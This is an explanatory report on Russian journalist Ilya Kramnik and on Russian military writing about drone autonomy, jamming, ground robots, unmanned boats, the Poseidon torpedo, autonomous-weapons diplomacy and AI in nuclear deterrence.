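# Ilya Kramnik on AI, autonomy and weapons in Russian military analysis

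## Who is Ilya Kramnik, and what has Kramnik written about military technology?

Ilya Kramnik (Илья Крамник) is a Russian military journalist and a research fellow at the Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations of the Russian Academy of Sciences (IMEMO RAN), a Moscow institute that works on foreign policy, economics and arms control. Kramnik's known articles cover the defence industry, naval policy and international security. Russian writers on these subjects can hardly avoid artificial intelligence (AI), because the war in Ukraine has made drones an everyday weapon and some now carry AI on board. No text by Kramnik on AI, autonomy or unmanned systems has been found, though one may well exist.

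### Career and published work

*Илья Крамник*, an author page on the website of the Russian business magazine Profile, describes Kramnik as a "military observer" and a research fellow at IMEMO RAN. In Russian journalism, a military observer (*voyennyy obozrevatel*) is a columnist who covers defence. The newest article on the page, dated 6 November 2026, is about the prospects of the defence industry in Siberia and the Far East. Its summary calls for Russia to make industry east of the Urals a priority for the coming decades.

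Kramnik has held the research post for at least four years. IMEMO listed Kramnik at its Center for North American Studies in a notice about "A Step Towards a Conscious International Policy", an article dated 12 August 2022 that Kramnik wrote for the website of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank. It is unclear exactly when either job began, but Profile keeps its portrait of Kramnik in a web folder from August 2018, so Kramnik may have been connected with the magazine since at least then.

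Another of Kramnik's RIAC articles dealt with the Russian edition of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an annual survey of armaments, disarmament and security. IMEMO prepares a special annex to that edition, so Kramnik was recommending a publication to which IMEMO contributes. IMEMO's undated notice *On the SIPRI Yearbook* reproduces what appear to be the article's opening lines. They describe warnings of a growing threat as a platitude, like remarking that Atlantic cyclones cause the climate of St Petersburg, but add that the process still needs recording and that the two institutes give readers a scientific basis for doing it. The notice identifies Kramnik only as a military observer, so it is unclear whether Kramnik already worked at IMEMO.

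In August 2022 MES Insights, a publication of the US Marine Corps University, quoted the "Russian military commentator" on Russia's new maritime doctrine. According to Kramnik, older definitions of national interests covered only the needs Russia could meet with its existing capabilities, while the new one starts from the needs and requires the state to create the means of meeting them. Kramnik also noted that the doctrine extends Russia's interests as a maritime power to all the world's oceans.

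In total, there are three signed articles, one for a magazine and two for a think tank's website, and one quotation in an American paper. None is an academic study, and four texts are far too few to show what share of a journalist's work covers any one subject.

### The outlets and the Russian state

IMEMO is part of the state-funded Russian Academy of Sciences. It reaches the public partly through state media. In January 2026, for example, it reported a round table on Donald Trump's first year in office at the press centre of the state-owned Russia Today media group. It also presents United Nations economic reports and works with SIPRI in Stockholm. Its fellows write from within an official body, but that body has a professional interest in how foreigners count and limit weapons.

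RIAC is close to the Foreign Ministry. The people in RIAC's *Experts* include a deputy director of the ministry's policy planning department and the press attaché of the Russian embassy in Ankara, alongside university researchers, some of them abroad. IMEMO's president, Aleksandr Dynkin, chairs RIAC's scientific council. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, counts RIAC among the think tanks that develop Russia's broader and more public strategic narratives, as distinct from the signals that officers send through the military press. An article on RIAC's website therefore reaches people close to policymaking, but it does not necessarily state government policy.

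Profile (Профиль) is a general business magazine with a separate military affairs section. Coverage of the war appears on its website under the heading "Operation in Ukraine", which is close to the official term, "special military operation".

That choice of words has a legal background. In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion began, Russia added two articles to its Criminal Code. Article 207.3 punishes spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. Article 280.3 punishes people who "discredit" the armed forces within a year of receiving an administrative penalty for the same offence. Courts have generally treated statements that contradict the Defence Ministry's account as false. An analyst in Moscow can still write about foreign weapons, industrial policy or the wording of a doctrine at little risk, but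 writing that a Russian drone hit the wrong target, or that the army's losses exceed the official figure, could lead to prosecution.

It is hard to say how far the pressure reaches into technical writing. *Russia Conference 2024* describes a country in which the authorities extinguish even minute dissent and opponents must choose between exile and prison, but that passage is about political opposition and may not apply to a column on shipyards or factories. Because of the laws, though, if a Russian analyst never mentions the failures of Russian autonomous systems, readers can infer very little about what the analyst thinks of them.

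### Automation, autonomy and human control

Arguments about AI in weapons depend on a few terms that writers often fail to distinguish. The broadest is *military AI*, which means software that does tasks such as recognising targets, navigating or sorting intelligence for armed forces. Most of this software does not fire weapons. The narrower terms are easier to understand through the example of a small attack drone with a camera and an explosive charge.

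In the first case, a pilot steers the drone over a radio link, watching its camera picture and commanding every turn until impact. The drone is an *unmanned system*, meaning that nobody is aboard. It probably also has some *automation*, meaning that it carries out fixed steps people set in advance. For example, a circuit keeps it level in the wind. The pilot has full control as long as the link holds. Electronic warfare, which means jamming radio links and satellite navigation or feeding them false signals, attacks that link.

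Now suppose the pilot marks a truck on the screen and hands the last stretch of the flight to software. The software finds the truck in each new camera frame, works out how far it has drifted from the centre of the picture and corrects the course. The machine now has some *autonomy*, meaning that it chooses its own actions within its task, without a command for each step. *Human control*, the part that a person keeps in a decision to use force, is limited here to marking the target. If jamming cuts the link after that, the pilot can no longer call off the strike.

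In the last version, an operator sends the drone to an area without marking a target. The software compares the camera image with the kinds of object it was trained to recognise, chooses a target and attacks it. This is an *autonomous weapon*, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations call these lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. People still decide whether to launch the drone, where to send it and what it should look for. They may also supervise the flight and be able to stop it, as long as the drone stays connected.

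A weapon's distance from its operator is a poor guide to its autonomy. A long-range drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch may travel for hours without a human command, but this is automation because the drone does not select its target. The software in the truck example has more autonomy, though it works for a few seconds.

Jamming creates most of the pressure to move from piloted drones towards the other kinds. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that these drones appeal to both Russia and Ukraine because they bypass electronic warfare, need fewer human operators, make up for human limits in identifying targets and speed up decisions. It found that neither side was using them at scale as of early June 2025.

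By September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, was saying that Russia had pulled ahead. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's account of Russian V2U and new Molniya drones that began flying under AI control that year, and of V2Us that struck petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Beskrestnov expected the long-range Shahed drones to start identifying targets with neural networks too. Beskrestnov speaks from one side of the war, but is a specialist with no obvious reason to overstate Russia's progress. However, the term "AI-driven" doesn't specify whether the drones choose their own targets. It could describe a V2U that flew to a petrol station someone had marked or one that selected the petrol station itself, and only the latter is an autonomous weapon.

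### What Russian military writers mean by "robot"

In Russian military usage, all three drones can count as robots, which causes persistent confusion in translation. In *Russian Robotics*, a study for the US Army, MITRE Corporation analyst Timothy Thomas (2021) collected Russian definitions of "robot" from 1983 to 2019. The definitions differ on whether a robot needs any independence.

The older definitions are broad. The Soviet *Military Encyclopedic Dictionary* of 1983 described an automatic machine with sensors and moving parts that can act purposefully as conditions change, and that takes over the functions of a human operator "partially or entirely". In 1991 Colonel A. A. Korabelnikov included both machines that work with a person's direct involvement and machines that follow a built-in instruction. In 2015 Igor Denisov, then deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian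 state agency for military research, gave a still broader definition that covered both remote-controlled platforms and systems that make decisions with incomplete knowledge of their surroundings.

Some Russian specialists found this too loose. Participants in a 2016 round table in the weekly *Independent Military Review* complained that people apply the word "robot" to toy radio-controlled cars, mass-produced drones and smart missiles. They proposed to keep it for systems with AI and a high or total level of autonomy. P. A. Dul'nev and three colleagues gave a similar definition in 2019 in *Military Thought*, the leading journal of the Russian armed forces. They defined a robot as a system that has AI, functions independently of humans and acts on a program it has created itself to suit its own condition and surroundings.

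Yet the same article uses the term "robotic strike complexes" for the Uran-9, the Nerekhta, the Platforma-M and other armed ground vehicles that fall well short of this. In Russian military language, a complex is a set of equipment that works together. Another 2019 article, by Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin, stated that only a human, working by remote control, could decide to open fire. The strict definition described the machines the writers hoped for, but they also applied the label to existing ones. Thomas reads the literature in a similar way, with full autonomy as a goal and the pairing of crewed and robotic vehicles as the practice. This reading is hard to reconcile with the warning in the study's introduction that humans may be losing command over their robots, which the Russian texts on strike vehicles do little to support.

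Dul'nev and colleagues also sorted robotic complexes by how they behave. A *programmed* one strictly follows a preset program, which is automation. An *adaptive* one adjusts itself by drawing on a stock of known situations. An *intelligent* one organises its own actions in real combat, while the human keeps "passive control" and perhaps decides on the conduct of the operation. The scale measures how well a machine copes with change, not who decides to kill. Even a landmine, which is about as simple as automation gets, explodes without anyone approving the moment.

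Unikum, a Russian control system that Thomas describes from the same 2019 article, shows the opposite combination. It can direct ten robotic complexes at once, assigning their roles, sending them to favourable positions without an operator's command and searching for targets. A human operator remains responsible for attacking any targets it finds. By the definitions above, Unikum has a good deal of autonomy but is not an autonomous weapon, as long as the operator actually decides whether to attack.

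Thomas worked from published military journals, none later than 2020, so the study shows how Russian officers and engineers wrote about robots before the full-scale war but offers little information about what the Russian military fields now. It remains useful for interpreting Russian forecasts. For example, S. Popov wrote in *Army Journal* in 2017 that robots should make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. Popov's definition of a robot included any machine that gathers information from its surroundings and acts on it "either autonomously or with an operator at a control panel", so the army could have met the target without fielding any weapons that pick their own targets.

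## What does Kramnik say about drones, combat robots and unmanned vessels?

There are no known texts by or quoting Kramnik on drones in Ukraine, Russian ground robots, unmanned boats or the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon. There is therefore no known forecast to compare with events, and it is unclear whether Kramnik shares the common view that jamming pushes armies towards autonomous weapons.

Other Russian specialists discuss the subject openly. In July 2026 Maxim Kondratyev, who founded a training centre for drone aviation, told the news site Lenta.ru that Russia was already using AI-based autonomous control on drones, almost entirely for military tasks. But he was describing Russian progress, which carries much less legal risk than describing Russian failures.

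### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

A piloted drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying the camera picture back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal.

The geometry favours the defender. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot transmits with power P from a distance D, and the jammer transmits with power p from a distance d, the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is roughly:

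(p / P) × (D / d)²

Suppose the pilot has a one-watt transmitter and is 10 km from a truck carrying a ten-watt jammer. When the drone is halfway there, the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. When it is 500 metres from the truck, the noise is about 3,600 times as strong. Engineers can partly offset this with directional antennas or frequency hopping, but the ratio still worsens as the drone approaches. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds of the flight, when the pilot most needs it.

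One remedy for jamming is to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds behind it. The cable carries the commands and the picture as light, so jammers have no effect. The pilot keeps full control until impact, with no autonomy involved, but the drone has to carry the weight of the spool, and the cable can snag or break.

Russia has invested heavily in fibre-optic drones. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian developers were fitting cables to cheaper drones to strike at longer range, and that Russian forces were trying to produce more fibre-optic drones to intercept Ukraine's heavy bombers. Developers had also reportedly introduced fibre-optic drones that work as repeaters for other drones, extending their range to as much as 60 km. Presumably the cable carries the signal most of the way and the repeater sends it on by radio.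 This reduces D, the radio distance in the formula, and cutting it from 10 km to 1 km makes the signal a hundred times stronger.

The other remedy is to let software take over when the link fails. The pilot marks a target, and the drone follows it using image recognition. *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, from Euromaidan Press, describes a video feed that Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, in which the drone locks on to its target and continues after losing its signal. (FPV, or first-person view, means that the pilot flies by the drone's camera.) The footage is fairly good evidence that the method works in combat, because it comes from the opposing side and not from a manufacturer's demonstration, but one clip can't show how often the method fails.

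Moving targets create a similar problem even without jamming. In July 2026 drones attacked moving tankers in the Taganrog Bay, an arm of the Sea of Azov. A drone flying to coordinates entered before launch would probably have missed. The military analyst Dmitry Kornev told the Russian business news site BFM.ru that Ukraine has drones that can home in on a target on their own, but he thought operators might have guided the drones in this attack through Starlink, the satellite internet network. The attack by itself is therefore weak evidence of autonomy. Kornev added that similar technology was appearing on Russia's Geran drones, the Russian version of the Shahed.

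Jamming creates pressure to make drones more autonomous, but it doesn't always require letting software choose targets. Near the front, controlling the drone through a cable may be enough. If it isn't, software that can track a marked target for a few hundred metres solves most of the problem, and a person still chooses the target. The case for letting software choose is much stronger for drones that fly too far for a cable and lose contact before anyone has seen a target.

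### How far the drone war has moved

Russia and Ukraine have both been trying to build such drones. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) described a race to automate targeting, battlefield analysis and coordination between drones, but found no large-scale use by early June 2025. These goals are very different. For example, software that sorts reconnaissance video can save an army a lot of labour without attacking anything.

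The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a similar distinction about Ukraine. Its paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found significant progress in partial autonomy, particularly for aircraft, while fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration. Human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack.

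The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* was more pessimistic about the future. It reported that developers were running into hardware barriers, and that full autonomy was "well out of reach" and likely to stay there. Following a marked truck is easier than choosing one, which means recognising a truck from any angle, under netting or in smoke, and then working out whose it is. Working out whose it is is particularly hard when both armies drive Soviet-designed vehicles. The processor that does all this has to fit on a cheap aircraft that will be destroyed on its first successful flight. But chips and recognition software improve quickly, so today's shortage of computing power is a poor basis for predicting that full autonomy will stay out of reach.

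The Russian V2U is the main reason to doubt that prediction. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* describes an electric attack drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres, several means of navigation and AI targeting. It can reportedly navigate and attack without any connection to an operator. The article also calls it "unjammable", though only "so far". This is plausible for the control link, since there is none to jam, but a drone that relies on a camera can still lose its way in fog or fail to recognise a well-hidden vehicle. The drone's ability to fly without a link also doesn't establish whether a person or the drone picks the target.

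dev.ua's *Ukrainian military officer reports Russian drone with AI* covers an earlier warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser who stated in September 2026 that Russia had pulled ahead in AI drones. He warned Ukrainian forces about a Russian drone with a petrol engine, onboard AI and a range of 100 km. Onboard AI would be most useful at that distance because it is far beyond the reach of an ordinary fibre-optic drone.

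The Kyiv Independent, by contrast, wrote in 2026 that the balance in the drone war had shifted significantly in Ukraine's favour and that Ukrainian programmes "at every level" had begun to outperform Russia's. It cited a large raid on Moscow in May, in which drones and cruise missiles struck targets including the heavily defended Moscow Refinery.

Both accounts could be correct, because Beskrestnov was comparing AI on board drones, while the Kyiv Independent was comparing whole drone programmes, including production and results. A country could have the better software and still lose more refineries. The two judgements are also some months apart, and each side copies the other quickly.

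It is still unclear whether either side uses autonomous weapons at scale. Neither account includes the figures that would settle this, such as how many drones chose their own targets in a given month and how many of those hit their intended targets. The June 2025 finding is eighteen months old, and the reported V2U strikes make it difficult to describe Russian AI drones as mere experiments.

### Russian ground robots

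Before the full-scale invasion, Russia's ground robots attracted much of the attention. In February 2021 the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia published a study of them, *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021). Later that year *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, included a chapter on military robotics.

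The most ambitious machine was Marker, an armed vehicle with object-recognition software. According to Army Technology, the Russian company Androidnaya Tekhnika began work on it in March 2018 for the state's Advanced Research Foundation and made combat and reconnaissance versions.

In 2021 the foundation reported that Marker had travelled 100 km in fully autonomous mode. Shephard Media's *Russian UGVs make headway of sorts* repeats that figure, but notes that Russians were still debating how to use unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). In October 2021 a wheeled Marker went to the space agency Roscosmos for trials at the Vostochny Cosmodrome.

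The journey is impressive if the foundation's account is accurate, because driving off-road is in some ways harder than flying. A drone at 100 metres has little to run into, while a ground vehicle has to detect whether tall grass hides a ditch. Hills and buildings also block its radio link, so it can lose contact even when nobody is jamming it. But the journey tested navigation, which is a different skill from telling an enemy vehicle from a friendly one. A robot could navigate very well while a human still made every decision to fire.

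Palavenis (2022) examined the equipment that Russian forces were using in the invasion of Ukraine and found only a small part of the autonomous and robotic concepts that Russia had shown in public. Even systems that Russia had used widely in Syria rarely appeared. Palavenis concluded that the technologies were neither numerous nor mature enough. The assessment covers the first months of the war, and for aerial drones it was soon out of date.

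It held up better for ground robots, at least into the following year. In January 2023 the politician Dmitry Rogozin claimed that Marker robots would go to Ukraine to counter the tanks that Western governments were preparing to send. The Popular Science article *Russia's robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* was sceptical. It described Marker as a long-running research project on how robots and humans could work together, which Russia was now promoting as a wonder weapon.

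Army Technology records that four Markers went to the war zone in February 2023. Four vehicles are enough for a trial, but they could hardly have affected the use of tanks along a front of about 1,100 km. Rogozin was right that Russia would send them, but the suggestion that they would matter against tanks was much less credible, however well the robots worked.

### Unmanned boats

Kramnik's known comments on the 2022 maritime doctrine are about how Russia defines its national interests at sea. They don't mention unmanned boats, although naval policy is one of his known subjects.

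Russia's experience with unmanned boats began with Ukrainian attacks, which helped to force the Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. According to European Security & Defence, the fleet moved to Novorossiysk and to Ochamchire in Abkhazia and shifted most of its operations to the eastern Black Sea. In March 2024 the British Ministry of Defence called the fleet "functionally inactive".

Russia then began building its own unmanned vessels. In April 2025, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine reported in *russia Is Stepping up Development of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (2025) that the Russian Defence Ministry had created an interagency council to speed up the work. Its projects included the Katran and Skvorets boats, a heavy boat called Vizir and a communications system called Germes.

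Communications are a serious problem for a small boat because its antenna is close to the water. Under normal conditions, two antennas at heights of h and H metres can reach each other over about 4.1 × (√h + √H) kilometres before the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. With one antenna a metre above the sea and the other on a 25-metre mast, that is about 25 km. A boat that travels further needs a satellite, a relay aircraft or enough autonomy to operate without a link.

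On 28 August 2025 a Russian unmanned boat struck the Ukrainian naval ship Simferopol. The strike showed that Russia could use the weapon successfully, but one success is little evidence of how often such attacks fail or how much the boat steered itself.

More recently, Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, reported that Ukrainian intelligence specialists had found boathouses for unmanned craft at Lake Donuzlav in Crimea, and that the Ukrainian navy soon afterwards announced the destruction of a Russian naval drone. The headline described Russia as playing catch-up. By contrast, Vladimir Putin said on Navy Day in July 2026 that Russia's unmanned surface and underwater craft were working effectively in the combat zone, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. His statement is weak evidence of their effectiveness, because presidents are expected to praise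 the navy on its holiday. The new base at Donuzlav is better evidence that Russia means to use these craft regularly, because navies rarely build boathouses for prototypes.

### Poseidon as an unmanned vehicle

Lemmer's *Poseidon*, a 2022 brief for the Hertie School in Berlin, describes the Poseidon as an unmanned underwater vehicle launched from a submarine and powered by a compact nuclear reactor. Lemmer writes that it has a practically unlimited range, can dive to 1,000 metres, has a likely speed of 70 knots and probably carries a two-megaton nuclear warhead. These figures are estimates, and sources differ on its length. Lemmer puts it at about 25 metres, while The War Zone's *Russia's New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025) gives 66 feet, or about 20 metres, and a weight of 110 tons.

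Lemmer's brief projected deployment in 2027. Putin announced a successful test on 28 October 2025, which The War Zone describes as the first long-range test from a submarine. Days later Russia launched the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed around the weapon and apparently able to carry six.

Lemmer asks how autonomous Poseidon is, and whether to regard it as a very large torpedo or an underwater drone. Part of the answer is that nobody could steer it for most of an 8,000 km journey, which would take about two and a half days at 70 knots. Seawater absorbs radio waves so strongly that only very low frequencies get through, and these carry very little information. A cable thousands of kilometres long is hardly practical.

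Poseidon is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. The crew can enter a port's fixed position before launch, so the journey there is mostly automation, as with a long-range drone that flies to preset coordinates. Avoiding obstacles or pursuing ships would require more autonomy. A group of warships could move well over a thousand kilometres in two and a half days, so Poseidon would have to find the group again and distinguish it from other traffic without help. It is not publicly known whether Poseidon can do that.

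## What does Kramnik say about the AI arms race, limits on autonomous weapons and nuclear risk?

There is no known text in which Kramnik compares Russia with the United States and China in military AI, takes a position on a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, or discusses how AI affects nuclear warning, command and deterrence.

Kramnik has dealt with nuclear arms control as an interviewer. In December 2020, after Joe Biden's election, he interviewed Aleksey Arbatov, who headed the Center for International Security at IMEMO, for RIAC's website. The two had held a similar conversation a year earlier. In the 2020 interview, *Arms Control Is to Be Maintained and Invigorated at All Costs*, Kramnik asked whether the next US-Russian treaty would have to cover non-nuclear strategic weapons, missile defences and systems in orbit, but neither man mentioned AI.

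Kramnik's interview questions reveal little about his opinions. When Arbatov said it would be hard to make progress on arms control while the two countries quarrelled about everything else, Kramnik replied "I agree" and moved on to technical matters. He may have meant it, or he may have said it only to change the subject.

### Russia's place in the competition

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Writers have quoted the remark ever since as evidence of Russian ambition, but it doesn't show whether Russia could lead. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, compared Russia's plans with its capabilities just before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Putin had declared 2021 the Year of Science and Technology, with November as the month of AI. Nadibaidze took this as a sign of the leadership's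 strong interest in AI, while noting that "AI" is an umbrella term.

Four years later, Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found that Russia was moving towards autonomous decision-making in small steps, particularly at the "tactical edge" (the units and drones closest to the enemy). This aim is much narrower than ruling the world, and more achievable. A drone needs a small model that can recognise vehicles on a cheap processor, and the war provides plenty of video to train it on and quick evidence of whether it works.

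"Sovereign" in Bondar's title describes a goal that Russia is still some way from reaching. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U attack drone used a Chinese computer built around a module from the American company Nvidia. Russia can't make comparable chips, and Western export controls make them harder to buy. Smugglers can supply enough small modules for thousands of drones, but smuggling in the equipment for a large data centre is much harder. Russia could therefore keep up with the United States and China in battlefield drones while falling far behind in the large models that analyse intelligence or write software.

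Russian and Chinese military writers describe the future of war in similar terms. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* describes a Russian expectation that weapons will undergo "intellectualization", with AI taking over creative functions traditionally regarded as human. But China makes many of the electronics that Russia has to import, so the shared vocabulary is weak evidence that their armies will fight in the same way.

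Russian diplomats describe the AI arms race as a danger. *Russia cautions against AI 'arms race'* (torre.news, 2025) reports that Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries trying to outpace their rivals with a technology they don't fully understand or control could threaten humanity's existence. He called for safeguards and regulation. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leaders down, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. The warning is harder to reconcile with Russia's resistance to binding limits on autonomous weapons.

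### Russia's case against a treaty

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

Russia argues that new binding rules on autonomous weapons, or a moratorium, would be premature. Its main premises are that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to these weapons and is sufficient, that governments have yet to agree on what they would be limiting, and that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Russia accepts that people should keep control over weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

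In a 2019 working paper for the Geneva talks, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as an unmanned technical means, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator. This is narrower than the usual definition. If a drone's operator chose the search area and could call the drone back, Russia could argue that the operator was involved, even if the drone picked its own target. It could also argue that a drone that explodes on impact is ordnance. A treaty using this definition might therefore leave out most of the attack drones that people are worried about.

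According to Azure Forum, Russia's public statements present AI as a tool that collects and analyses data for a human who makes the final decision, while its military thinkers expect much wider use. Officials may be describing current systems and military thinkers future ones, so the difference isn't necessarily hypocrisy, but it makes the official assurances a poor guide to what Russia will build.

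Russia has often been nearly alone in voting against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed one by 152 votes to 4, with Russia, Belarus, India and Mali against. A year later a further resolution passed by 166 to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. These resolutions called for reports and consultations and didn't ban anything, so Russia was opposing even a modest move to a forum where it has no veto.

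On 21 November 2026 governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Presumably Russia accepted the decision because it can still oppose a treaty when the text is ready.

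### The objection to Russia's position, and the reply

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the development of humanitarian law, disagrees that existing law is enough. In 2021 it recommended binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people, and restrict the rest.

The main argument for such rules is that humanitarian law requires people to make judgements about particular attacks. For example, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If software picks the target an hour after launch, the commander has to make that judgement without knowing what the drone will hit or who will be nearby.

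Russia replies that the commander remains responsible for launching the weapon, as with any other weapon. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody could be held to account. But a commander who fires a cruise missile at a bridge knows that the target is a bridge, while one who sends out an autonomous drone may know only the area and the kinds of object it will look for. The commander could make a much better judgement if the area were small, the flight short and civilians absent. A binding rule could require such conditions, but Russia would leave them to each army.

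Russia has also accepted specific rules before, on weapons that general humanitarian law already covered. It is a party to the convention's protocols on landmines and blinding laser weapons. The laser protocol is particularly relevant because governments agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. Autonomy is much harder to define than a blinding laser, as Russia could point out, but that is a reason to negotiate a definition.

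*Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026), from the Russian business news outlet РБК, relays a warning by The Economist that military systems may decide faster than people can assess the consequences, so that a clash between two armies using AI could escalate out of control. The commander's responsibility does little to answer this further objection. For example, one side's drones might fire on a patrol they have wrongly identified as hostile, and the other side's systems might strike the drones' base within seconds. Each response might be lawful on the information available, even though neither government chose the battle. Humanitarian law governs how armies fight but does very little to regulate how quickly they respond to each other.

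### Why limits would be difficult even if Russia agreed

The Russian specialists Marianna Yevtodyeva and Sergei Oznobishchev of IMEMO argue that the growing market for unmanned systems is another obstacle to limiting them. This is plausible, because as the market grows, more countries stand to lose sales or weapons under a restriction. Governments are also unlikely to ban parts such as cameras and small processors, which have civilian uses.

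But a large market doesn't rule out a treaty. More than 160 countries have joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which were cheap and very common. Russia, China and the United States never joined, so a treaty may change the behaviour of most countries without binding the strongest armies.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, presents a more general idea under the heading "technological predetermination" in slides on the threats from military AI and attempts to regulate it. He matches technologies with the strategies that followed them. He pairs railways, the telegraph and conscription with the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for a quick war of encirclement. He also pairs machine guns and artillery with trench warfare, and aircraft with strategic bombing.

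If technology determined strategy so strictly, there would be little point in negotiating over autonomous weapons. But the list includes only technologies that armies adopted, so it can't show how often they held back. Most of the armies that fought in the Second World War had poison gas and didn't use it on the battlefield, partly because they feared retaliation. The Schlieffen Plan also failed, even though railways had made it possible.

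Verification may be the hardest problem. Kramnik's interview with Arbatov illustrates the difficulty for nuclear weapons. Arbatov explained that negotiators have mostly limited launchers, missiles and aircraft, which inspectors can count. Counting stored warheads would mean sending foreign inspectors into closed cities, with security officers following them everywhere. Arbatov thought an agreement on this was far off.

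Software would be harder still, because two identical drones can be programmed differently, one to wait for an operator to mark a target and the other to choose its own. An army could turn one into the other with an update after the inspectors had left. A treaty could more easily limit what outsiders can observe, such as where armies use the drones, or require armies to keep records of who approved each strike, though they could falsify those records.

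### AI and nuclear deterrence

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first. It depends largely on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Arbatov told Kramnik that the greatest new concern was the development of accurate long-range non-nuclear weapons, because they could threaten parts of the nuclear forces and their command systems. Previously only nuclear weapons could do that. Arbatov wanted the next treaty to cover these weapons and expected the United States to object strongly.

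AI could add to this danger by making nuclear forces easier to find. SIPRI (2025) warned that autonomy in systems capable of striking an opponent's nuclear forces may undermine stability even if nobody connects AI to nuclear weapons themselves. A simple calculation illustrates the problem. If an attacker finds a mobile missile launcher with probability f, and destroys a launcher it has found with probability k, the expected number of survivors out of N launchers is:

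N × (1 − f × k)

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker destroys 90 percent of those it finds (k = 0.9). If the attacker finds 30 percent of the launchers, about 73 survive. If software that searches satellite and drone images raises the share it finds to 90 percent, only about 19 survive, even though the attacker's missiles are no better.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and specialist in nuclear forces, was fairly confident that this would not make a first strike attractive. In a paper summarised in a 2022 report by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, he concluded that countries would maintain nuclear deterrence at the necessary level for the foreseeable future, despite new technologies. The example gives some support to this view, since 19 surviving launchers could still destroy many cities, even without the submarines at sea.

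But missile defences weaken that reassurance, because it is easier to intercept 19 missiles than 73. A government also has to plan for the worst case. If it suspects that an opponent can find its launchers, it may disperse them early in a crisis or prepare to fire on warning, and the opponent may take that as preparation for an attack. *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025) is closer to this concern. Stefanovich, who works at the IMEMO centre that Arbatov headed, considers rapid technological progress alongside worsening international relations. This makes sense because governments are more likely to fear a new technology when they already distrust the country that has it.

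AI could also affect the decision to launch. SIPRI warns that military AI may shorten the time leaders have to decide, and that a recommendation they can't examine may bias them towards acting. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. An AI system could help an officer in that position by checking other sensors within seconds. But the officer could also find it harder to disagree with the system if it had been right for years and gave no reasons.

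The Soviet Union had already automated part of its nuclear command. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) covers research by the journalist Nicholas Thompson into Perimeter, a retaliation system from the mid-1980s. In Thompson's account, officers would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the General Staff, it would give officers in a bunker the authority to launch. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed that Perimeter still existed.

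Perimeter is an automated system, but in this account people still make the final decision. It may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The danger is that sensors and communications could fail together, leaving a few officers to decide with very little information.

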